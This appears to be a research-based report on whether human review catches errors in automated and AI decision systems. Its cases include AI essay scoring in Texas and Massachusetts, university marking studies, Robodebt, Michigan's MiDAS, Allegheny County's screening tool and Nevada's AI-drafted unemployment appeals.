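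This is most true of essays. In a maths paper, a reviewer may see in seconds that the AI misread a line of working. It also depends on how the board marked essays before. A board that already pays two people to mark each essay can save money by replacing one of them with an AI, and still have a person mark every essay in full.

Reviewing every AI mark would also hold the AI to a stricter standard than people. In England, a second person usually doesn't check a human examiner's mark unless the board selects the script for a quality check or someone queries the result. A stricter standard for AI is partly justified, because a fault in an AI system can affect every script in the country, while a careless examiner affects only the scripts she marks.

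### Texas: people mark the doubtful answers

Texas uses AI to score most written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored every answer in English first, while people score every answer in Spanish. The engine is a statistical model, not a chatbot. It learns from answers people have already scored, using features such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety.

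Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) promises that at least a quarter of the answers will then go to trained human scorers. The agency's technical report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, explains how it picked them for the reading and writing tests:

- about 10% at random;
- answers where the engine's confidence in its own score was in the lowest tenth;
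- answers with unusual features, such as many words the engine had not met in training.

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them, and their score is final. In spring 2024, people scored about 2.74 million of 9.69 million answers, or 28%. The other 6.95 million kept the engine's score.

The low-confidence flags make scores more accurate for students whose answers the engine scores with low confidence, but they don't help a student whose essay it scores badly with high confidence. The random sample can show how common such essays are, but it corrects only those it includes.

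Some answers get a zero without anyone looking at them. The engine attaches a "condition code" to unusual or inadequate responses. According to the technical report, only three of the nine codes send an answer to a person, although the 2023 description gives the impression that they all do. The other six codes, for answers that are blank, too short, mostly copied from the test paper and so on, bring an automatic zero. In third grade, where children are eight or nine, these codes applied to almost 16% of essays, mainly because the essay had eight words or fewer or at least 80% of it matched the test materials. A zero for a blank page is easy to defend, but a child who copies a lot and adds a couple of good sentences of her own has a better claim to a human reader.

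The best evidence for the engine is the random sample, because people scored it without seeing the engine's scores. The agency reports that the engine met the performance criteria on every question. For short answers, these include matching human scorers about as often as they match each other. The Austin Chronicle reported in 2026 that the agency hired roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

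School districts point to the results of human rescoring. A district or parent can request a human rescore for $50, which the agency waives if the score changes. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests and 35% received higher scores. At one high school, seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Statewide, scores had changed on 28% of the about 21,600 tests rescored by then.

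These figures don't measure how often the engine is wrong. Districts request rescores for tests they expect to improve, and the agency never lowers a score on review, so ordinary disagreement between two markers can only show up as an increase. Some of the original scores also came from people. The agency stresses that the higher scores are a tiny share of more than 3 million reading tests, but that comparison is misleading in the other direction because nobody asked for a rescore of the vast majority.

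When an appeal court ruled against the districts in July 2025, Chief Justice Scott Brister added that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human scorer agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is true, but a different kind of rescore could provide better evidence. The agency could give scorers a mix of human-scored and engine-scored answers without telling them which is which, and let scores go down as well as up. If the engine's scores moved further than the human scorers' did, or more often upwards, the districts would have a much stronger case.

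Third grade would be the place to start. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly two in five by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Even though the district chose which tests to submit, disagreement between reasonable markers seems unlikely to explain such large gaps so often. The scoring engine also gave the most automatic zeros in third grade in 2024, though that may not be related to the score changes.

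Texas was still using the engine in September 2026. That month the Texas Education Agency raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but The Texas Tribune reported that the changes were to short typed answers that the engine had not graded. The agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025) says that a new law replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year.

### Massachusetts: a teacher finds the error

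Massachusetts also has an engine score its state test essays, and people rescore 10% of them as a check. In 2025, about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays received wrong scores because of what the state called a temporary technical issue. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) describes how the error came to light.

Each summer the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit her students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent read three of them. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The district told the state, whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state said it had resolved the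 problem by early August.

The 10% check hadn't already exposed the fault, although about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores should have been in it if the checked essays were a random tenth. Those 140 would have been fewer than one in 500 of the 75,000 essays checked, too few to change the average agreement rate much. A sample check can show that an engine works well overall and still miss a rare, serious fault, unless someone also looks at the individual essays where the two scores are far apart.

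The teacher could see that a zero was implausible because she knew the student, information the statistical check lacked. The state's preliminary results gave her a reason to look while the score could still be fixed, so this was human review before the final decision, although nobody had assigned her to review the engine. Relying on this kind of review would be risky, because a teacher may not notice a score that is two points too low and has less reason to report one that is too high.

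Massachusetts's education department (DESE) still describes combining automated and human scoring, with people checking a percentage of answers and scoring any that the engine can't.

### Virginia Tech: two separate readings

Virginia Tech uses parallel judgement for its admissions essays. A person and an AI each score every essay, and a second person reads any essay whose two scores are far apart. This can save the university time compared with having two people read every essay.

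How well this works depends on how far the reader and the AI must disagree before a second person is brought in. A narrow limit will make staff reread many essays over differences that don't matter, while a wide one can leave disagreements unchecked even when they affect an applicant's chances. The arrangement also depends on the AI making different mistakes from people, which researchers have begun to measure.

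### How far AI marks differ from human ones

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led at Cambridge, tested three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) on real student work. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays from 125 student volunteers at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. All had counted towards the students' results between 2022 and 2025, and academics had marked them in the usual way.

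The team gave the models a good chance to succeed. It tried 27 versions of the instructions for each, varying how much of the marking criteria the model saw, whether it knew how marks are usually distributed, and how it had to reason. It picked the best version using a fifth of the essays and then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. (The final results include the essays used for picking, so they may be slightly flattering.)

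British universities group marks into degree classes, such as a First for 70 and above and an Upper Second for 60 to 69. The combined AI mark fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The average gap between the AI and human marks was about five marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and eight at Manchester Metropolitan. Most classes are ten marks wide, so a five-mark gap often changes the class.

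Academics also disagree with each other about essay marks, so these numbers should be compared with the agreement between human markers. OpRaise judged that the correlation between AI and human marks was close to the level expected between two human markers at Cambridge, and lower at the other two universities. It based this comparison on typical agreement across the sector rather than a second human marking of these essays, so we can't say how many of the 37% of Cambridge essays that the AI put in a different class would also have changed class with a different academic.

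All three models pulled marks towards the middle. An essay that a person gave 75 typically received several marks fewer from the AI, and one that a person gave 50 received several more. Telling the models about this tendency and asking them to correct it did not remove it. The models also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary, although these features had almost no relationship to the human marks.

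Averages can hide this problem completely. If a class's essays averaged 60, an AI that gave every essay 60 would match that average exactly, but its marks would be useless for telling students apart. In a smaller study, Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports that the overall marks in this study were also fairly close to the human ones on average but matched poorly from one essay to the next.

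Asking several AIs doesn't help much either. The OpRaise models agreed with one another more closely than with the academics, so much of their error was shared. They were also very consistent when the team had them mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, with Gemini and Claude giving identical marks at least 98% of the time. A university that tested its AI only by running it twice would therefore not find out if it undermarked the best students both times.

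OpRaise's advisers were more open to having AI mark alongside a human marker and sending large disagreements to a person for review, which University of Cambridge (2026) describes as a "second pair of eyes". The AI's tendency to give marks near the middle of the range would affect this use as well. If a marker rightly gives an excellent essay 80, the AI's mark will often be low enough to trigger a review, so reviewers will spend a lot of time on marks that were right. If a tired marker gives the same essay 64, the AI's mark may well be similar, and nobody will look again. The flags would be least useful for students whose work is unusually good or bad, unless the university adjusted for the bias first.

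All three companies have released newer models since the study, and a university choosing today would probably use those instead. They may well do better than the study's percentages suggest. The large differences between universities are a more lasting reason for caution, since the same models with the same instructions did much worse at one university than at another. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on structured questions, essays and scientific plots, and found that the validity of their marking depended strongly on the type of task. OpRaise advises universities to test any system on their own assignments before using it.

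Supporters of AI marking cite better figures. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which marks for tens of thousands of answers agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and lower-confidence answers went to people. The association, which represents the industry among others, doesn't give the subject, the type of question or what counted as agreement. These details matter because 91% might be poor for one-word science answers but would be remarkable for long essays.

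### University rules and academic judgement

Universities differ on whether AI may mark students' work. The University of Melbourne allows AI-supported marking if staff review the result. The University of Sydney bars AI marks in summative work, which counts towards a grade. Melbourne's rule is a form of mandatory human review, so its effectiveness depends on how carefully staff check the marks. Sydney's rule avoids that problem by excluding AI marks from the decision, but it also loses any time a good system would have saved.

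Other bodies concentrate on who is responsible. City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, lets its centres use AI to help with marking, but *Using AI with confidence* makes assessors fully accountable for the marks they give. Like Italy's rule for officials, this policy gives assessors a reason to check the AI's work but no extra time to do it.

Universities in England have another reason to care whether a person really marked the work. Students who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58.

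Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could weaken the protection that academic judgement gives universities against student complaints. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can also examine whether the procedure was fair and the facts of a case, including who or what decided the mark.

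If a lecturer reads an essay and decides it is worth 58, the OIA can't help a student who disagrees with that mark. But if the lecturer only glanced at an AI's 58 and approved it without reading the essay, the student can argue that no expert ever formed an opinion of the work. The OIA can look into that, and the student doesn't have to argue that 58 was wrong.

This is Dickinson's reading of the rules, not a ruling, but I find it persuasive for marks that nobody has checked. It applies less clearly to a lecturer who sees the AI's mark, reads the essay and agrees. She has formed an opinion, even if the AI influenced it, and colleagues who mark together influence each other too. But it would be hard to prove afterwards that she had formed one, as it would be for the benefits officer who approves a finished draft. A university could protect itself by having markers write down a provisional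 mark and a reason before they see the AI's mark.

Dickinson links this to Williamson's point about efficiency, since an AI's first pass saves time mainly when the academic doesn't redo the thinking. He also cites an experiment in which Greek teachers were less likely to correct an overly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it. So a university that adopts AI marking to save staff time may save the most time on the marks it would find hardest to defend.

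### What an AI-writing flag can show

Many universities and schools have also used AI detectors in decisions about misconduct. These programs estimate whether an AI wrote a piece of text. A flag means that the text resembles AI writing in the ways the detector measures. It can't show who typed the text, whether the student used AI for ideas or for whole paragraphs, or whether the assignment allowed AI.

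How much a flag proves also depends on how many students are cheating. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and 50 of them had an AI write theirs. A detector that flags 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones will flag 40 cheats and 19 honest students, so about a third of the flagged students are innocent. If only ten students cheated, it will flag eight cheats and about 20 honest students, and most of those flagged are innocent. The detector is equally accurate in both cases. (These rates are invented, and real ones vary with the detector, the type of writing and how much the student edited the text.)

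*Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) is Ofqual's advice to exam boards. According to Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, Ofqual wants boards to treat AI detection tools as a source of evidence and not as the only basis for a finding, because the tools produce both false positives and false negatives.

Requiring a person to review an AI detector's flag doesn't solve the problem by itself. An examiner who doubts an AI's mark can read the essay and apply the mark scheme, but a misconduct panel that doubts a flag can't settle the matter by rereading the essay, because the question is how the student produced it. A second detector may only repeat the first one's mistake. The panel needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history, a check of whether the references exist, and the student's explanation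 of the argument.

Dickinson describes a case, published by the OIA in July 2025, in which an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The evidence included a detection tool's result. The university denied the claim, and the marker explained how they had marked the work. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the detector's result.

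That seems right, because the marker could describe what they did, while the detector's result was only an inference from the wording. A student accused because of a flag may be able to give the same kind of account, supported by drafts and notes. A university that trusts its marker over a detector would need a good reason, beyond the flag, to trust the detector over that student.

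## What has human review achieved in public agencies?

Public agencies seldom publish how well their reviewers perform, so the most detailed records come from inquiries, audits and lawsuits. Because these usually follow a failure, the well-documented cases are worse than typical ones. But the records show what staff could see and change, and how the errors were discovered.

The two best-known failures, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, applied fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense. They are still relevant because an officer reviewing a wrong debt notice has much the same job whether a simple formula or a language model produced it. If anything, the job is easier with a formula, because it makes the same mistake every time.

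### Australia: taking the officer out

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a royal commission's later overview of this old procedure. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. The officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay records.

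Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation. The department piloted the scheme in 2015 and put it fully online in September 2016. Recipients had to explain any mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed their employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The system would count A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim, although she had declared her income correctly.

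Averaging income was the online scheme's normal method. By 27 January 2017, it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the scheme. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

Staff had little opportunity to intervene in Robodebt. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online scheme calculated debts and notified people. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters and told compliance officers to send recipients back to the website.

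Staff who knew about a mistake could not always stop it. A Senate committee chapter, reproduced in *Robodebt* (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt should have been on hold while a tribunal reviewed it. She kept getting calls demanding repayment. The agency first suggested to her advocate that the calls were a scam, then admitted that its computer was making them and that staff couldn't override it.

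This left the recipients to find the errors, as Mrs Pugh would have to under refusal with appeal. Robodebt made that harder because the department wrote to people at old addresses about income from as much as five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could have predicted that most debts would go unchallenged.

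The people who received the debts made the errors public. By December 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, and newspapers and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month to explain what was wrong with averaging. The government defended the scheme for almost three more years. It stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, during a court case, and agreed in 2020 to cancel the debts and repay the money.

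In June 2026 a federal judge approved A$475 million in Robodebt compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

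IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. I think that is right about the old procedure, which protected people by requiring officers to get better evidence before deciding that anyone owed money. But the 2015 trials show that not every kind of human review gives this protection. In those trials, staff did by hand what the online system later automated, and they still relied on the employer's figure when a recipient didn't respond. An officer could follow those instructions carefully and raise the same wrong debt.

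The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems, but it did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision. An expert could have found the fault in Robodebt's averaging rule by reading the rule, without checking individual cases.

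### Michigan: comparing automated and staff-assisted findings

Michigan offers a comparison that Australia doesn't, because the state later rechecked both fully automated fraud findings and findings in which staff had played some part. Its unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. A 2020 opinion in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how it worked:

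1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a claimant's records and those of employers, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
3. MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
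4. If the claimant didn't appeal or pay, the system started taking tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. People who did not reply were treated as guilty, and many did not reply because they had moved or no longer checked an account they had used only to claim benefits. Some learned of the accusation when the government took their tax refund.

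Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and then rechecked the old cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the agency's percentages.

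| How the agency originally handled the case | Fraud findings | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer resolved it | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer started it and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

(The better-known figure of 93%, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier recheck of only some of the cases.)

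Investigators may have cut the error rate by about half, but these figures can't prove it. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start.

The table also leaves out any false accusations that investigators reviewed and dropped, because it contains only people whom the agency penalised. The published figures therefore don't show what share of wrong flags investigators caught. Suppose investigators received 100 flags, of which 85 were wrong, and dropped 73 of the wrong ones. Of the 27 remaining fraud findings, 12 would be wrong, which is an error rate of 44%, even though investigators had caught 86% of the wrong flags. The error rate would also be 44% if only 44 of the 100 flags were wrong and investigators approved all 100, catching none of the errors.

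It is also unclear how much the staff did. In one case, an employee typed the claimant's old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases, which the system closed about four hours later. In another, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the log showed the automated process completing the last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Finally, a reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Wrongly finding fraud is still a serious error, because that finding brought the penalty. One woman faced a bill of $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

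Staff took some part in about 9,900 findings that the agency later withdrew. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the reason was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Another 15% were reversed because staff reached the claimant and got new information, which they could in principle have tried to do the first time.

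An investigator in Michigan could make the same mistake as Robodebt by following the agency's method. The court found that staff could decide cases using the same rules as MiDAS, and under those rules an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud whether a person or the system decided.

The agency's consultants, CSG, had proposed something closer to mandatory human review. MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it, but any examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. In hindsight, that reluctance looks like one of the agency's better safeguards.

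Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in November 2022 it announced that it had chosen a contractor to replace MiDAS.

### Poland and Spain: staff who rarely disagree

In Poland and Spain, a person was involved in every case and could change at least some results, but seldom did.

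Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Panoptykon thought many clerks lacked the time to question the result or worried about justifying a change to their managers. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

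Spain's VioGén system has helped police assess the risk of domestic violence since 2007. After a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a standard form and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the calculated level about 95% of the time. Spain introduced a revised version of the system in 2025.

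Both figures are *override rates*, the share of all outputs that staff change. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, can come from careless reviewers or an accurate system, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the system is wrong.

A simple limit helps here. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so

*catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.*

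If two job centres each handle 1,000 people and change five profiles, both have an override rate of 0.5%, but they may catch very different shares of the errors. If six profiles were wrong at the first centre, its clerks caught at most five of them, or 83%. If 200 were wrong at the second, its clerks caught at most 2.5%.

The same limit applies to VioGén. If the software sets the risk too low in 5% of cases, officers who raise the level in 5% of cases could be catching every such error, but if it does so in 20% of cases, they are catching a quarter at most. The share they actually catch could be well below these limits, because some of their changes will be mistakes. When the software sets the risk too high, the error goes uncorrected however good the officers are.

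The error rate is hard to estimate. Payslips can usually show whether a benefit debt is correct, but a risk level is a prediction, and one outcome doesn't prove it wrong. A woman with a low score may be attacked even though the risk really was low, and a woman with a high score may be safe because the police protected her. The Polish profiles couldn't be checked against outcomes at all, since no record shows which kind of help would have suited someone best. In both countries, the most practical test would be a blind second assessment of a sample of cases.

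### Allegheny County: screeners who knew more than the score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made possible a comparison that is usually missing. Call screeners at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to predict how likely the children in a report are to be taken into care or reported again. It displays a risk score from 1 to 20.

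Screeners make the decision themselves, so the score is an aid. But if the predicted risk of a child going into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from bad data. Database queries had returned zeros even when, for example, a family had a history with child welfare services. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have given screeners false scores about real children, so the fault was a rare chance to study how screeners responded to them.

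In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that the tool should have displayed, then compared both the displayed and the recalculated scores with the screeners' decisions. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate because screeners had no choice about them.

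The screeners did use the tool. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after its launch, but their choices changed. Of the reports that would be labelled "mandatory" under a correct calculation, they sent 58% for investigation before the launch and 71% after.

They also departed from the tool often, and more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the reports that carried the label on screen, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The clearest difference was among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

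| Was the displayed score too low? | Share that screeners sent for investigation | Share of investigated reports that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almost 60% | More than half |
| No | About 30% | 15% |

The screeners picked out many of the families whose risk the tool had understated. If they had relied only on the displayed scores, the two groups would have had similar investigation rates, because their scores were similar. The last column suggests that the screeners chose well, since social workers who visited the families with understated risk offered services much more often.

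De-Arteaga and colleagues think three conditions probably explain much of the result, although a study of past decisions can't test each one. Screeners could hear or read what the caller had reported, which the score did not include. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had turned it into a zero. They had all learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to reach a decision without it.

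The screeners did less well at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. Even in the highest band, 57% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels led to an investigation. Some of those investigations were probably justified, because a family just below the cut-off is still at high risk, so the 57% should not be read as a failure rate, or the other 43% as a catch rate. "Wrong" in this study means different from what the tool should have displayed, and even the correct score could be wrong about a child's risk.

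Still, this is good evidence that people can correct a faulty score in real work. It shows what an exception to Green's general doubts about human oversight can look like, without refuting them. The screeners had a separate source of evidence and had to make their own decision, whereas an investigator in Michigan could satisfy the rules by noting that a questionnaire hadn't come back.

Allegheny's approval rule, like the one CSG proposed for Michigan, required staff to get a manager's agreement before departing from the strongest recommendations. Allegheny's screeners still rejected about a third of those recommendations, but a rule like this might deter staff who have less evidence of their own to show a manager.

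There are two reasons to expect worse results elsewhere, or later in the same office. First, new screeners may never learn to decide without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether they would do as well. Second, correcting individual cases didn't immediately lead anyone to the fault, which the county has since fixed. A screener can put one oddly low score down to chance, but someone who compared the overrides across hundreds of calls might have noticed that many involved families with a history the tool had missed.

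### Nevada and the Home Office: reviewing what AI writes

Generative AI can give the reviewer a complete decision with reasons, or a summary that replaces hours of reading, whereas Allegheny's tool shows only a number and the screener does the reasoning. Agencies have used generative AI in casework for only a short time, so there is much less evidence about it.

Nevada uses Google's AI to draft decisions on unemployment appeals. Claimants at this stage have been refused benefits or are in a dispute about them, and they rely on a person to correct any earlier mistake. A state official called an appeals referee hears each case by video. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the AI then compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and laws and recommends a decision. A referee checks the findings and the law before deciding whether to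 approve the draft.

Nevada began working with Google in September 2023 and had hoped to use the tool from 2024, but its accuracy was lower than officials wanted. The Associated Press story *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (Arab Times, March 2026) reported that the rollout was under way, at a total cost of $2.6 million. The delay is mildly encouraging because the state tested the system and did not release it on the original schedule. Neither the accuracy tests nor the rollout shows how well referees catch the remaining errors.

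Officials' main argument for the tool is that it saves time. A referee takes about three hours on average to review a hearing and write a decision, while the AI can produce one within five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The five minutes doesn't include the referee's check of the draft. If a proper check takes an hour, the state saves two hours per case, which would still be a large gain for people waiting for money. If managers expect referees to finish in five or ten minutes, the state saves more time, but referees can do little more than read the draft.

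Hopkins similarly says of public bodies in general that an AI tool that saves ten minutes of drafting may create fifteen minutes of checking. He thinks organisations should measure this checking and know who does it. For Nevada, the useful figures would be how long referees spend on each draft, how often they change the outcome, and how often a second referee who hasn't seen the draft would decide differently.

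The time spent on a case can reveal bad review more easily than it can prove good review. An opinion piece in The Nevada Independent compares Nevada's plan with American health insurers, where doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too short to consider a case. A referee who spends 40 minutes might have checked the transcript thoroughly, or might have spent most of that time polishing the wording of a wrong decision.

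Nevada's referees may have one of the advantages that Allegheny's screeners had. A referee who conducted the hearing heard the witnesses and can notice if the draft omits or misstates an important answer. An official who gets only the transcript and the draft has less information. Today's referees also know how to write these decisions themselves, though they may get worse at it if they stop. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became less able to spot even obvious errors.

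A missed error could be hard to correct. *Speed, Accuracy and Risk* (2024), an article on the Nevada plan, notes that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If a draft misstates why someone left their job and the referee signs it, the claimant may be unable to have a judge reweigh the evidence. The article also warns that referees may feel pressure to approve drafts quickly.

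The UK Home Office has tested a smaller role for generative AI in asylum cases, where it summarises the applicant's interview and a caseworker makes the decision. In an evaluation published in April 2025, the Home Office reported that the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript.

The Home Office removed those faulty summaries from the pilot. That was the responsible choice with real asylum claims, but it meant the pilot couldn't measure how many of the errors caseworkers would have caught. Catching them would have been difficult, because a summary saves time only if the caseworker doesn't read the whole transcript, and an omission may be impossible to notice without reading it. References let a caseworker quickly check a statement in the summary, such as the date of an arrest, but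 they don't help her find something the AI left out.

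## Do reviewers catch AI errors in experiments?

Unlike the Home Office in its pilot, experimenters can leave errors in the AI's output, because no asylum claim or exam result depends on the participants' answers. They give participants an output they know is faulty, along with the evidence, and record what participants do with it.

Experiments can measure how many errors people catch and whether they catch fewer when they believe an AI made them. The two results need to be interpreted separately, because a reviewer who misses half of all errors, whoever made them, would still miss half without the AI.

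### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran the experiment with Greek teachers that Dickinson cites in his argument about academic judgement. Each of the 1,339 working teachers saw a student's answers to an exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 already attached. A list next to the work stated whether each of its five parts was right or wrong. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

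The 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were right and the fair mark was 8. It was too high in the lenient version, where only one part was right and the fair mark was 2. The experiment randomly assigned each teacher a version and a label attributing the 5 to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. No AI had marked anything, so a difference in results between the two labels can only come from what teachers believed about the source.

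Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who accepts the 5 in the harsh version leaves a gap of three points, and one who raises it to 7 leaves a gap of one. The last column below shows the average gap divided by the original three-point error.

| Version | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Average remaining gap | Share of the error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
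| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.38 points | 46% |
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | AI | 1.58 points | 53% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.93 points | 64% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | AI | 1.81 points | 60% |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the mark came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Because the labels were assigned at random, adjustment should not matter much, so it is safer to treat the size of the effect as uncertain than to rely on the 22% figure. The 95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.50 points, includes both estimates.

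For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, but this doesn't rule out an effect. The adjusted estimate is 0.11 points in the AI's favour, with an interval from 0.63 points in its favour to 0.41 points against it, a range that includes effects as large as the one for the harsh mark. Goulas and colleagues found better support for the idea that direction matters when they analysed both versions together, because the label's effect differed significantly between them.

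Whether teachers thought they were checking an AI or a colleague matters less than how much error they left in either case. Teachers had a list of which parts were right, and each part was worth two points. Even so, those who thought they were checking a colleague left almost half of the harsh error in place, a gap of about 1.4 points, and nearly two-thirds of the lenient one.

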